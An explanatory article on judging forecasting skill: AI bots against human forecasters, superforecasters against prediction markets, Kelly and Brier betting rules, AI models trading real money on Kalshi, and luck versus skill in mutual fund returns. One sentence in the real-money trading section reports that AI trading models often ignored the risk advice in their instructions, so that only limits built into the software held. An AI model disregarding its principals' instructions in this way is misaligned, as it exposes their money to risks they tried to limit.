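Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. In each season of its contest, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as AI bots, which can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus scores the median or average forecast of the ten best bots against that of the professionals, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The bots trailed by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for that summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. The best individual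 forecasters are still human, but the number of professionals who beat every bot fell from nine in the spring to four in the summer. These results are stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. That also resolves the objection about a frozen baseline, though not the one about discussion and updating. The results don't show whether either side would have beaten a market price.

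### Superforecasters against interest-rate markets

Central-bank decisions allow that comparison because they occur regularly and interest-rate futures imply a probability for each outcome. These futures also attract far more money than most event contracts. Good Judgment's *Monetary Policy Radar* reports that the *Financial Times*, which tracked the results independently, found that superforecasters beat the futures market on the Federal Reserve's decisions in 2023 and 2024 and were doing so again in 2025. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes the newspaper's estimate that they were 30% more accurate on average in 2024–2025. The company has an interest in publicizing these findings because it sells forecasts, which *Alternative data* invites readers to buy.

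In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski, a data scientist at Good Judgment, compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks. Each forecast gave probabilities for a rise, a cut and no change. With every meeting weighted equally, the superforecasters did better, with a Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. They were also ahead on 76% of the 1,756 daily comparisons, but that figure is much less informative than it sounds because the comparisons come from only 25 meetings.

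Counting how often a forecaster beats the market can reward overconfidence. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters held at 100% for a rate cut at the Fed's September 2025 meeting while the market was in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut. Against a market probability of 92%, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by 0.006 if the cut comes and worsens it by 0.154 if it doesn't, so it has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 96%. But someone who rounded every 92% up to 100%, on events whose true chance was 92%, would beat the market about 23 times in 25 despite a worse average score.

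The average scores are better evidence, because they count the size of each miss. The superforecasters' lead of 0.024 is also too large to come from rounding up such forecasts. But Karvetski reports no test of whether 25 meetings are enough to rule out chance, and the four banks were often responding to the same economic news, so their decisions weren't fully independent. Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* (2025) also found that Polymarket's prices before the December 2025 meeting followed the futures market, so Polymarket isn't a separate benchmark.

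Good Judgment attributes the edge to superforecasters not overreacting. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures prices swung sharply toward an end to rate increases. The superforecasters barely adjusted their forecasts, since the Fed hadn't signaled a change in policy, and they were right. The edge could also come from futures prices being distorted measures of probability. Investors who fear a banking crisis may pay extra for a contract that gains when rates fall, just as they may for one that pays out in a recession. A superforecaster could then forecast more accurately than the price without knowing anything the traders didn't.

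The *Financial Times* also tested an AI system on Fed decisions from November 2024 onward, with precautions against it having learned the outcomes in training. By Good Judgment's account, it did as well as the market but no better. According to its written reasoning before the April 2026 meeting, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers, so it was in effect copying the market price and would be expected to match the market's accuracy.

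Outside finance, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored both sets of forecasts for 16 US Senate races, as they stood the day before the November election. The superforecasters did better, scoring 0.086 to Polymarket's 0.101. These scores assume that the Democrat won in Alaska, where votes were still being counted, and the lead would be larger if the Republican won. Most of the lead comes from four races that Democrats won, in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, where the superforecasters had given them better chances than the market had. These could be four separate good judgments or a single correct view that Democrats would do well that year, and we can't tell which from one election.

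## Turning a better forecast into profit

A forecaster whose probabilities are more accurate than those implied by market prices still has to decide what to bet on and how much to stake. Betting too much or dividing the money badly between contracts can turn a good forecast into a loss.

### What overconfidence costs a Kelly bettor

As in the earlier Kelly examples, q is the price of a Yes contract and r is the chance the trader believes, while p is the true chance. A trader who stakes a fraction f of their wealth on Yes gets f/q contracts per dollar of wealth. Each dollar becomes 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and 1 − f if it doesn't. Gains and losses multiply from one bet to the next, so long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these factors, which the trader expects to be

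r ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − r) ln(1 − f).

At the maximum, the slope with respect to f is zero, so

r(1 − q)/(q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − r)/(1 − f),

and solving for f gives the Kelly stake, f = (r − q)/(1 − q).

The formula uses the trader's belief, not the true chance. Suppose each bet in a long series costs 50 cents and has a true 60% chance of winning. The table shows how traders with different beliefs fare, and what $1,000 becomes after 100 bets, 60 of which win.

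| Belief | Stake | Average log growth per bet | $1,000 after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 0.015 | $4,500 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | $7,490 |
| 65% | 30% | 0.015 | $4,370 |
| 70% | 40% | −0.002 | $783 |
| 80% | 60% | −0.085 | $0.21 |

All five traders are on the right side of the price. The one who believes 80% has the highest average profit on a single bet, 12% of their wealth. But a win multiplies that trader's money by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4, so one win and one loss leave 64% of it. The high average comes from rare sequences with far more than 60 wins, and in a typical sequence the trader loses about 8% per bet.

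Growth turns negative at a belief just under 70%, where the stake is about twice what it should be. Staking too little sacrifices much less growth, since half the correct stake keeps three quarters of it. This is a good reason to bet less than one's own estimate suggests. If the trader who believes 80% stakes half the Kelly amount, their stake matches the one in the 65% row and their wealth grows. According to *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for decisions over long series of bets, the horse-racing bettor Bill Benter staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount for this reason, and also had to limit his bets because they moved the odds.

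Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, show that adding an option, the right to trade an asset later at a fixed price, can also make a Kelly portfolio robust to errors in the estimated probabilities. They show this in a simple model with two outcomes.

The table can also be read as a comparison of log scores. Substituting the Kelly stake into the two wealth factors gives the factors used earlier, r/q and (1 − r)/(1 − q), whose logarithms are the forecaster's log score minus the price's. Averaging over the true chances gives

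growth = p ln(r/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − r)/(1 − q)),

which is the expected log-score gap over the price. A Kelly bettor's money therefore grows in the long run only if their forecasts have a better log score than the price. The 80% forecast fails this test. Its expected log score is 0.105 below that of someone who knows the true chance, while the price's is only 0.020 below.

### A betting rule for the Brier score

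Beating the price on the Brier score doesn't protect a Kelly bettor in the same way. Gu and colleagues looked for a way to bet that would. They proved that every proper scoring rule has a matching betting rule, for which

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The score gap is the forecaster's accuracy edge under that scoring rule. The divergence measures how far the forecast is from the price and is never negative. The liquidity loss is the extra amount a trader pays because their own buying pushes up the price. If the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, anyone with an accuracy edge can expect to profit.

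For the Brier score and a Yes/No contract, the trader buys 2(r − q) Yes contracts, or 2(q − r) No contracts if r is below q. The trader can multiply all bets by any constant. The divergence is (r − q)². If the event happens, the profit before any liquidity loss is 2(r − q)(1 − q), which equals the Brier gap, (1 − q)² − (1 − r)², plus the divergence. The same algebra works if the event doesn't happen, so profit equals the Brier gap plus the divergence on every single bet as well as on average.

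The trader who believed 80% would buy 0.6 contracts under this rule. Each is worth 10 cents more than it costs, so the expected profit is 6 cents. The forecast's expected Brier score is 0.28 and the price's is 0.25, so the score gap is −0.03. Adding the divergence of 0.09 gives the same 6-cent profit, so this trader can profit on average despite being less accurate than the price. The theorem doesn't cover growth or the risk of going broke, and someone who multiplied these bets by too large a constant could still lose everything.

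On a single Yes/No contract, a forecaster who is closer to the truth than the price always bets in the right direction, so a bet of any size has a positive expected profit. With several events, whether the forecaster profits can depend on the size of each bet. Suppose four events are all priced at 50 cents. The forecaster correctly gives the first a 70% chance, but gives each of the other three 52% when the true chance is 42%. The forecaster has a better average Brier score than the price, but buying one contract on each event earns an expected 20 cents on the first and loses 8 on each of the others, for a net loss of 4 cents. Under the Brier rule, the forecaster instead buys 0.4 contracts on the first event and 0.04 on each of the others, for an expected profit of about 7 cents.

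Events with more than two outcomes raise a similar problem. Gu and colleagues give an example in which both the market and the forecaster are badly wrong.

| Outcome | Price | Forecast | True chance | Contracts, Kelly | Contracts, Brier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 cents | 64% | 10% | 0.8 | −0.32 |
| B | 10 cents | 32% | 10% | 3.2 | 0.44 |
| C | 10 cents | 4% | 80% | 0.4 | −0.12 |

With several outcomes, a bettor can make the Kelly bet by dividing all their wealth among them in proportion to the forecast. The table shows what a dollar buys. The expected payout is 0.8 × 10% + 3.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 80%, or 72 cents, so the bettor loses 28 cents on average. Under the Brier rule, where a negative number means buying No, the expected profit is 14 cents.

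Gu and colleagues blame the loss on Kelly betting's assumption that the forecast is the truth. The scoring rule matters too. The forecaster beats the market by 0.06 on the Brier score, summed over the three outcomes, but does worse by 0.64 on the log score. The log score gap arises mainly because the forecast gives the most likely outcome 4%, while the price gives it 10%. The loss therefore follows from the growth formula. The betting rule that matches the log score, which buys ln r − ln q contracts on each outcome, would also lose money here.

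Gu and colleagues also prove that the matching rule is essentially the only one with this guarantee. For any other way of dividing the bets, there are true probabilities at which the forecaster has the better score but still loses money on average.

### Spreads, fees and price impact

In Hanson's market maker, the divergence and the liquidity loss cancel exactly, so expected profit equals the accuracy edge. If the true chance is 60%, the trader who moved the price from 50 to 60 cents would have earned $4.05 on average if he had bought all 40.5 contracts at 50 cents. Because the price rises as he buys, he pays $2.04 more than that, which reduces his average profit to $2.01.

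In an order book, the loss depends on what other people are offering. Suppose a trader knows that the true chance is 60%, and the book contains offers of 100 contracts at 52 cents, 200 at 55 and 500 at 59. The first group is worth $8 more than it costs, the second $10 and the third $5. A fee of one cent per contract reduces these to $7, $8 and nothing. The trader can stake $162 for an expected profit of $15, and having more money wouldn't increase that profit.

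The gap between buying and selling offers also reduces the edge. Gu and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by scoring the forecast against the offer the trader would accept, and by making no bet when the forecast lies between the two offers. A trader who sells before the outcome is known pays the gap again. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap is often 2 to 5 cents, so a trader who buys at 50 cents may be able to resell for only 48.

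*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks bets by expected return per month to account for how long each one ties up money. An expected return of 10% over ten days counts as 30% a month, while an expected return of 20% over sixty days counts as 10% a month.

### The rule applied to AI forecasts

To test the betting rules, Gu and colleagues used 94,453 forecasts on Kalshi and Polymarket events. The forecasts came from 14 AI models. Some models were run with several prompts, which made 18 entries in total. Each entry covered at least 600 events that had since been decided. The simulation used the buying and selling offers at the time of each forecast and assumed the bets wouldn't change those offers. One of the five researchers works for Kalshi's research arm, and the exchange has an interest in showing that good forecasters can make money.

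The table shows results under the Brier rule for the six entries with a statistically significant profit and two others. Letters mark different prompts. The two middle columns split the return, in percentage points of the money staked, into the part due to the score gap and the part due to the divergence.

| Entry | Brier edge over price | Score gap | Divergence | Return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
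| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | 0.0076 | 11.7 | 27.2 | 38.9% | 27.4 to 50.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0039 | 12.3 | 16.7 | 29.0% | 16.7 to 42.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | 0.0039 | 8.7 | 19.2 | 27.9% | 21.1 to 34.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0033 | 10.9 | 15.9 | 26.7% | 14.4 to 41.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0028 | 10.2 | 15.8 | 25.9% | 13.4 to 38.9 |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | −15.4 | 32.2 | 16.8% | 2.3 to 33.3 |
| Qwen 3.5+ (B) | −0.0342 | −58.4 | 64.0 | 5.6% | −2.1 to 13.3 |
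| Gemma 4 31B | −0.0339 | −52.4 | 45.6 | −6.8% | −13.2 to −0.1 |

The first five were more accurate than the price by less than 0.01, yet returned at least 25%. A small advantage in accuracy can produce such a return because the rule stakes very little when the forecast is close to the price. The ten entries not in the table returned between −6% and 7%, none significantly different from zero.

Disagreeing with the price is not profitable in itself, although the divergence provides most of the return even for the best models. If the price is exactly right, any forecast that differs from it has a negative score gap that cancels the divergence on average. If the forecast is exactly right, the score gap and the divergence are equal on average. Claude Fable 5 came fairly close to that, with a score gap of 12.3 and a divergence of 16.7, whereas Qwen's errors cancelled nearly all of its divergence.

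GPT-5.5 (B) made money even though it was less accurate than the price, as did the trader who believed 80%. Such a forecast contains information the price lacks but exaggerates it. Before costs, the Brier rule makes money on average exactly when mixing some small share of the forecast into the price would improve the price's Brier score. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system from Bridgewater AIA Labs, gives a similar result for heavily traded markets. The system was less accurate than the market, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the market alone.

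The simulated traders' returns depended heavily on how they divided their money. For the five entries that beat the price, equal bets on every market would have returned only 2% to 9%. Gu and colleagues also constructed four artificial forecasters that were equally accurate but differed from the price in different ways. When all four were more accurate than the market, the Brier rule returned 38% to 49%. When all four were less accurate than the market by the same amount, the same rule lost 30% to 77%. The log rule lost less in that case because it bets less when a forecast is far from the price.

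Full Kelly betting lost everything for 17 of the 18 entries and gained about 1,250% for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is hard to reconcile with the growth formula, because the five most profitable entries also beat the price on the log score. The likely reason is how the simulation set the stakes. Gu and colleagues' printed formula divides the gap between the forecast and the price, q, by 1 − q on both sides of the market, but a Kelly stake on No divides it by q. They also allowed borrowing when the stake exceeded the bettor's wealth. If the price is 98 cents and the forecast is 22%, the printed formula gives a stake of 38 times the bettor's wealth, while the correct stake is 78% of it. The simulation is therefore weak evidence against Kelly betting itself.

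The assumption that bets don't move prices matters most for the most profitable trades. In January 2026, a Kalshi contract on whether Dallas would get more than two inches of rain that month offered Yes at 98 cents and No at 5. Gemini 3 found that only 0.48 inches had fallen by January 23 and estimated the chance of Yes at 22%. A simulated purchase of No returned 1,900%. But market prices also implied that more than three inches of rain was likelier than more than two, which is impossible. Gu and colleagues suggest that thin trading or slow updating may have caused this. A real trader might have found only a few contracts for sale at 5 cents.

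These results seem to conflict with ForecastBench, where Dominus found no entry that clearly beat the price. Part of the difference is that Dominus corrected for 527 tests, while Gu and colleagues did not correct for their 18 entries. Chance alone would rarely make five of 18 look better than the price. But judging from the published intervals, only Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) would pass a strict correction for 18 tests, and no entry would pass one for 527. Gu and colleagues also had many more forecasts, which makes a small edge easier to detect. Cassi's lead over the price on ForecastBench was 0.022, larger than any in the table but measured much less precisely.

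The questions and prices also differ. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for a better forecast. Its scores also use a newer price than the one entrants saw. Gu and colleagues used the price at the time of the forecast, which is the right comparison for a trader. But when there is little trading, even a current offer may have been posted before the news that a model has just read.

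### Trading with real money

Gu and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026, starting with $200. Every two hours, the system made new forecasts for contracts closing in two to 14 days and adjusted its holdings toward those given by the Brier rule. To save on fees, it didn't reconsider a contract it had traded until the price had moved by at least 10 cents. The researchers excluded some types of contract in advance, such as those on whether a public figure would say a particular word. They also dropped a contract on the month's top AI model because its rules didn't specify which ranking would decide it.

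The account grew to $360.67, a return of 80%. The system traded 2,657 contracts across 129 markets and paid $26.31 in fees, or about one cent per contract. Only 236 of its 396 orders were filled, so even with an account this small, the system often couldn't trade at the price it set.

One profitable trade was on whether the US president would sign any executive order between April 19 and 25. While Yes was on offer at 66 cents, Gemini cut its estimate from about 77% to 31%, because the order then in the news dated from April 18. The system bought 35 No contracts at 37 cents. The Yes and No offers added up to $1.03, so Gemini's edge was 32 cents per contract, 3 cents less than the gap between the Yes price and its estimate. The president signed no executive orders that week, and the system made $19.23 on the market as a whole, with at most $15.21 invested at any time.

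Luck probably accounts for much of the 80% return. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%. The score gap contributed 72 percentage points and the divergence only 8. If Gemini's probabilities had been exactly right, the score gap should have been no larger than the divergence on average, so the results were far better than its own forecasts implied. Gu and colleagues present the test as a check on whether the method could survive real trading costs, not as reliable evidence of profit.

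In a larger experiment, from January 12 to March 9, 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi. The models chose their own bets, up to 15% of the account per market, and all six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. Losses on Polymarket over the last four weeks averaged only 1.1%, but the models traded less there and could search the whole exchange for opportunities. The amount of research a model did did not correlate with its results.

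Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.5% in the Kalshi experiment, whereas Gemini 3 gained about 14% in a simulation by Gu and colleagues covering 9,721 markets. The bet-sizing rule may explain some of the difference, but so could the markets, dates and trading costs. Models in the Kalshi experiment could trade every 15 to 45 minutes, and Gemini made 664 trades. According to Wang and colleagues, the models often did not follow the risk advice in their instructions, and only the limits built into the software were effective.

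Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of bet sizing by applying five sizing rules to the same archived Polymarket forecasts from their own trading system. For contracts that hadn't settled, they used the latest market price.

| Rule | Trades | Staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Stake proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
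| $10, only if the gap is more than 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
| $10, excluding old prices, low confidence, thin trading and overlapping bets | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Same exclusions, a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. Staking in proportion to the gap is close to the Brier rule, under which only forecasters with an accuracy edge can expect a profit. Here, proportional staking put the most money on the largest errors. The one profitable rule made the same 42 trades that lost 4.7% with equal stakes, so its profit depended on how it divided the money among them.

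## Telling skill from luck in a track record

An account that grows by 80% in 26 days, as Gemini's did on Kalshi, may belong to a good forecaster or a lucky one. Luck averages out as a record gets longer, but it does so slowly, and many records are too short to tell the two apart. Judging a record takes five steps:

1. Choose the benchmark before looking at the results.
2. Count how many independent bets the record contains.
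3. Work out how far luck alone could move the result over that many bets.
4. Demand a stronger result if the record is the best of many.
5. Test whoever passes on results that came later.

The benchmark is what the person could have earned without skill. For a bettor it is the price, and for a fund manager it is usually an index fund that holds similar assets. Choosing the benchmark after seeing the results can make almost anyone look good. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the S&P 500 index of large US companies rose 10% and an index of small companies rose 24%. A fund that gained 15% would have beaten the first index by 5 percentage points and trailed the second by 9.

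### How many bets it takes

Suppose a bettor buys contracts at 50 cents and wins 55% of the time in the long run, for an average return of 10% per bet. Over 100 bets, someone with no skill wins 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and has about an 18% chance of winning at least 55. A record of 55 wins is therefore weak evidence of skill.

Researchers usually call a result significant if luck alone would produce one at least as extreme, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. Over n bets, that requires a win rate about 0.98/√n above 50%. For an 80% chance of passing the test, which statisticians call 80% power, the true win rate has to be higher still, by about 0.42/√n. Setting the sum of the two equal to the bettor's edge gives

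1.40/√n = 0.05,

so n is about 780. With only 100 bets, the same bettor would pass about one time in six. A 60% bettor needs about 190 bets and a 51% bettor about 19,600, because halving the edge roughly quadruples the number.

It takes more bets to tell skill from luck on long shots, because a few wins decide the result. Someone who buys contracts for 5 cents that are worth 6 earns 20% on average, twice the return of someone who wins 55% of even-money bets, but needs about 3,900 bets.

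These figures assume that the bets are independent, unlike the daily comparisons between superforecasters and Polymarket on central-bank decisions. Even a slight correlation matters when there are many bets. If every pair among 1,000 equal bets has a correlation of 0.01, the average result is as uncertain as that of 91 independent bets. If a bettor relies on one view of the economy for hundreds of trades, the correlation between them could easily be higher.

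The usual test for investment returns divides the average yearly excess return by its standard error. The result is called a t-statistic, and a value of about 2 is significant at the 5% level. If the yearly excess return has a standard deviation of σ, the standard error after T years is σ/√T. The economist John Cochrane writes this in his teaching notes as "Luck = sigma / root T".

If a manager beats the benchmark by 2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, the expected t-statistic after T years is (2/5)√T, or 0.4√T. It reaches 2, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, after 25 years. The manager has only about an even chance of passing that threshold by then, and an 80% chance takes about 49 years.

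### Luck in a probability contest

The mathematics department at York, where MacKay works, runs contests in which people give probabilities for every match in a football tournament. MacKay won the first, on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, with a Brier score of 0.298. The runner-up was only 0.002 behind.

MacKay shows that the difference between two people's average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N, where N is the number of questions and δ is the typical difference between their forecasts. If their forecasts typically differ by 10 percentage points, this is 0.01 over 100 questions, so a lead of less than about 0.02 could plausibly be luck. MacKay used 0.02 as a rule of thumb for the football contest and concluded that the winner had probably been lucky. If the top two forecasts had typically differed by 10 points, a lead of 0.002 would have had to last for 10,000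 matches to reach two standard deviations.

The runner-up had been submitting probabilities taken from bookmakers' odds. MacKay discovered this after switching to more cautious forecasts for the last few matches, to protect the lead, and noticing that they almost matched those odds. So the contest results couldn't be used to distinguish the winner from someone who copied the odds.

A forecaster who knows the true chance of every event can still lose to one who doesn't. Suppose every event has a 50% chance. The informed forecaster says 50% each time, while a rival says 40% or 60% at random. The rival has about a 16% chance of beating the informed forecaster over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. Against 20 such rivals, the informed forecaster would finish first only a few percent of the time over 100 questions, and about two thirds of the time over 400.

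### The best of many

If a million people each toss a fair coin 20 times, about one of them should get 20 heads, since each person's chance is one in 1,048,576. That person's record would look like overwhelming evidence of skill to someone who didn't know how many others were tossing coins.

The same problem arises with more ordinary records. Suppose 1,000 people each make 780 even bets. Ten of them have a true win rate of 55%, and the rest have no skill. The usual test picks out about eight of the ten, but also about 25 of the other 990, because 2.5% of them pass by luck. About three quarters of the people it picks out therefore have no skill.

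One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of people tested. This removes nearly all the lucky winners, but a bettor who wins 55% of the time then needs about 2,400 bets for an 80% chance of passing. Another remedy is to test the 33 apparent experts on 780 new bets. About six of the eight skilled bettors should pass again, along with at most one or two of the lucky ones.

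Neither remedy works if the failures are missing from the data. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, note that fund companies commonly start funds with their own money and open them to the public only if the returns are good. If a company starts eight funds with unskilled managers, and each fund has an even chance of beating its benchmark in any year, on average one will beat it three years in a row. The company can then advertise that fund and close the others.

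Public funds also disappear, especially after poor returns. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues ranked US stock funds by their returns from 2016 to 2020. Over the next five years, 23% of the funds in the bottom quarter merged or closed, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. A list of today's funds therefore leaves out more poor performers than good ones.

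### What mutual funds' returns show

Researchers usually measure a fund's performance by its alpha, the average return beyond that of a passive portfolio with similar risks. Net alpha is what investors receive after fees, and gross alpha adds the fees back. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) traces the idea that managers lack skill to Michael Jensen's 1968 study of fund performance. The most influential later study, by Mark Carhart in 1997, used net alpha and found no evidence of skilled managers.

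Carhart also added momentum to the benchmark. From 1984 to 2006, a strategy of buying shares that had recently done well and selling those that had done badly earned an average of 0.79% a month. Without momentum in the benchmark, a manager who happened to hold last year's winners could look skilled for a second year.

Fama and French simulated the range of results that funds would produce if they all had zero alpha. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, using 3,156 US stock funds from 1984 to 2006. They then drew 273 months at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated every fund's t-statistic. Using the same months for all funds preserved the correlations between their returns. Researchers have since applied a related randomization test to Polymarket accounts.

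The table compares the average of 10,000 such simulations with the actual results, before any adjustment for momentum.

| Percentile of funds | t-statistic, simulated with zero alpha | Actual, after fees | Actual, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

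An alpha of zero after fees means a manager has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs. Actual funds did worse than simulated funds with that level of skill at almost every percentile, and only about the top 2% matched the simulations. Before fees, the best funds did better than expected from luck alone, and the worst did worse. This is moderate evidence of skill, since about 8% of the simulations produced a higher figure at the 95th percentile than the actual funds did.

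Fama and French estimate that true gross alphas have a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, which would put about 16% of funds above 1.25%. The average fund's expenses were about 1.3%, so a minority of managers may be good enough to cover their fees, but they are hard to identify. Over the average fund's record of just over nine years, a manager with the 0.4 ratio from the earlier example would have less than a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result.

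The simulations can miss real skill as well. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested the method on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. Because the method draws months at random, a fund with 23 months of returns might get only 11 in a simulation. Such small samples can produce enormous t-statistics by chance, which make the threshold for skill too high for real funds. Even with complete five-year histories, the method detected the presence of skilled funds in at most 22.4% of trials in their main test. On average, the highest measured alpha among the skilled funds was lower than the highest among the unskilled ones.

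Harvey and Liu found that the method used in a 2006 study by Kosowski and colleagues often detected skill where there was none. That study had reported that a substantial share of funds outperform. The Fama–French method had the opposite fault, tending to miss real skill. After correcting it, Harvey and Liu put the evidence for outperformance somewhere between the two studies' results.

### Estimating how many funds are just lucky

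In 2010, Laurent Barras, Olivier Scaillet and Russ Wermers tried to estimate the number of lucky funds. They calculated a p-value for each fund, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme if its true alpha were zero. For funds whose alpha really is zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. So if 375 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5, and all 375 have zero alpha, there should be about 750 zero-alpha funds in all. At the 5% level, about 38 of those would have significant results by luck, and half of them, about 19, would look like winners. The researchers subtract those 19 from the number of apparent winners.

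By this false-discovery method, an estimated 75% of US stock funds had zero alpha after expenses, 24.4% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha.

The method's weak point is its assumption that every fund with a high p-value has zero alpha. A fund with a real but modest alpha and a short record can easily have a high p-value. *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) found in simulations that the method classified 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% a year as having none. For alphas of 1%, the figure was 90%. Adding funds doesn't help, because each record is as noisy as before. Even 200 years of data might not be enough.

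They also point out that the original results are inconsistent. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alpha before expenses, but the same method estimated that only 10% do.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), in a reply also called *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*, extended the data from 2006 to 2018 and reduced the 65% error rate to 32%. The method would still miss about a third of funds with worthwhile alpha, so the finding that only 0.6% of funds beat their benchmarks is weak evidence that skilled managers are that rare.

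When returns are this noisy, it helps to look for evidence of where a profit comes from. Berk and van Binsbergen cite a 2007 study by Cohen and colleagues, which found that managers bet more on companies they were connected to through their social networks, and did significantly better on those shares than on their other holdings. Luck alone wouldn't explain that pattern, or the link between personal traits and accuracy in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues.

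### The newest scorecards

The best-known scorecards of active funds come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which licenses its indexes to passive funds and so benefits when active funds look bad. In 2025, 79% of active US large-company funds trailed the S&P 500, and 67% did in the first half of 2026. Over the 20 years to 2025, 95.0% of US stock funds trailed a broader S&P index, according to figures quoted in Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure*. That count includes funds that closed during the period. Bond funds did better in the first half of 2026, when an average of 38% across the bond categories trailed their benchmarks.

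Costs alone can produce high failure rates over long periods. If no manager had any skill, every fund cost 1% a year, and luck moved yearly returns with a standard deviation of 5%, about 58% of funds would trail their benchmarks after one year and 81% after 20. A high failure rate shows that buying an average active fund is a poor choice, but some managers may still have skill.

Persistence, the tendency of those who did well to keep doing well, is a more direct test. Ganti and colleagues report that of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there in each of the next four years. If rankings were random, only 0.6 funds would be expected to stay, so zero was the most likely result. Of the 334 funds in the top half, about 15 (4.5%) stayed there for all four years, compared with 21 (6.25%) expected by chance, a difference that luck could easily explain.

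Even a skilled manager is also unlikely to have a long winning streak. The manager with the 0.4 ratio beats the benchmark in about 66% of years, but has only an 18% chance of doing so four years in a row.

In the same scorecard, 49% of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023 stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance. This persistence may not reflect skill, because funds with similar holdings rise and fall together. The three-year rankings suggest how strong that effect can be. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2020–2022, 49% were in the top quarter for 2023–2025, compared with only 6% of the previous top quarter. Independent luck wouldn't turn so many of the worst funds into the best, but a change in which kinds of shares were doing well could. If a ranking doesn't adjust for the kinds of shares each fund holds, readers can therefore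 mistake the effect of those holdings for skill, or overlook a skilled manager whose kinds of shares did badly.

Some bond funds did keep performing well. Of the 38 high-yield funds in the top quarter for 2016–2020, 47% were in the top quarter again for 2021–2025. Skill could explain this, but so could a lasting willingness to buy riskier bonds.

### If money follows skill

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that investors should not expect skilled managers to earn them extra returns. Suppose a manager can make $10 million a year more than the benchmark, but no more than that however large the fund grows. Investors see the good returns and put in more money, which the manager places in an index. The table shows such a fund as it grows, with an unskilled manager for comparison.

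| | Assets | Gross alpha | Fee | Net alpha | Taken from the market | Fees collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled manager, early on | $200 million | 5% | 1% | 4% | $10 million | $2 million |
| Skilled manager, later | $1 billion | 1% | 1% | 0% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Unskilled manager | $1 billion | 0% | 1% | −1% | $0 | $10 million |

The skilled manager's returns get worse even though their skill hasn't changed. Once net alpha reaches zero, investors have no reason to add more money, and the manager keeps the whole $10 million.

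Berk and van Binsbergen therefore measure skill by value added, which is a fund's gross alpha multiplied by its assets. In Peter Lynch's first five years running Fidelity's Magellan fund, its gross alpha was 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, it was 0.2% a month on assets that grew to more than $10 billion. Value added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, although judged by alpha alone, Lynch had lost most of an early advantage that might have been luck.

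Berk and van Binsbergen found that the average actively managed US fund, including those that hold foreign shares, added about $3.2 million in value a year. Differences between funds lasted as long as ten years. Size alone can't explain a lasting positive average, since a large fund without skill is as likely to lose money to the market as to take money from it. Investors also seemed to recognize skill, because a fund's current fee income predicted its future value added better than its past value added did.

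The gains were uneven across funds. In the same study, according to CXO Advisory, the average fund added $270,000 a month, but the median fund lost $20,000. More than half of the funds therefore added no value, though all of them charged fees.

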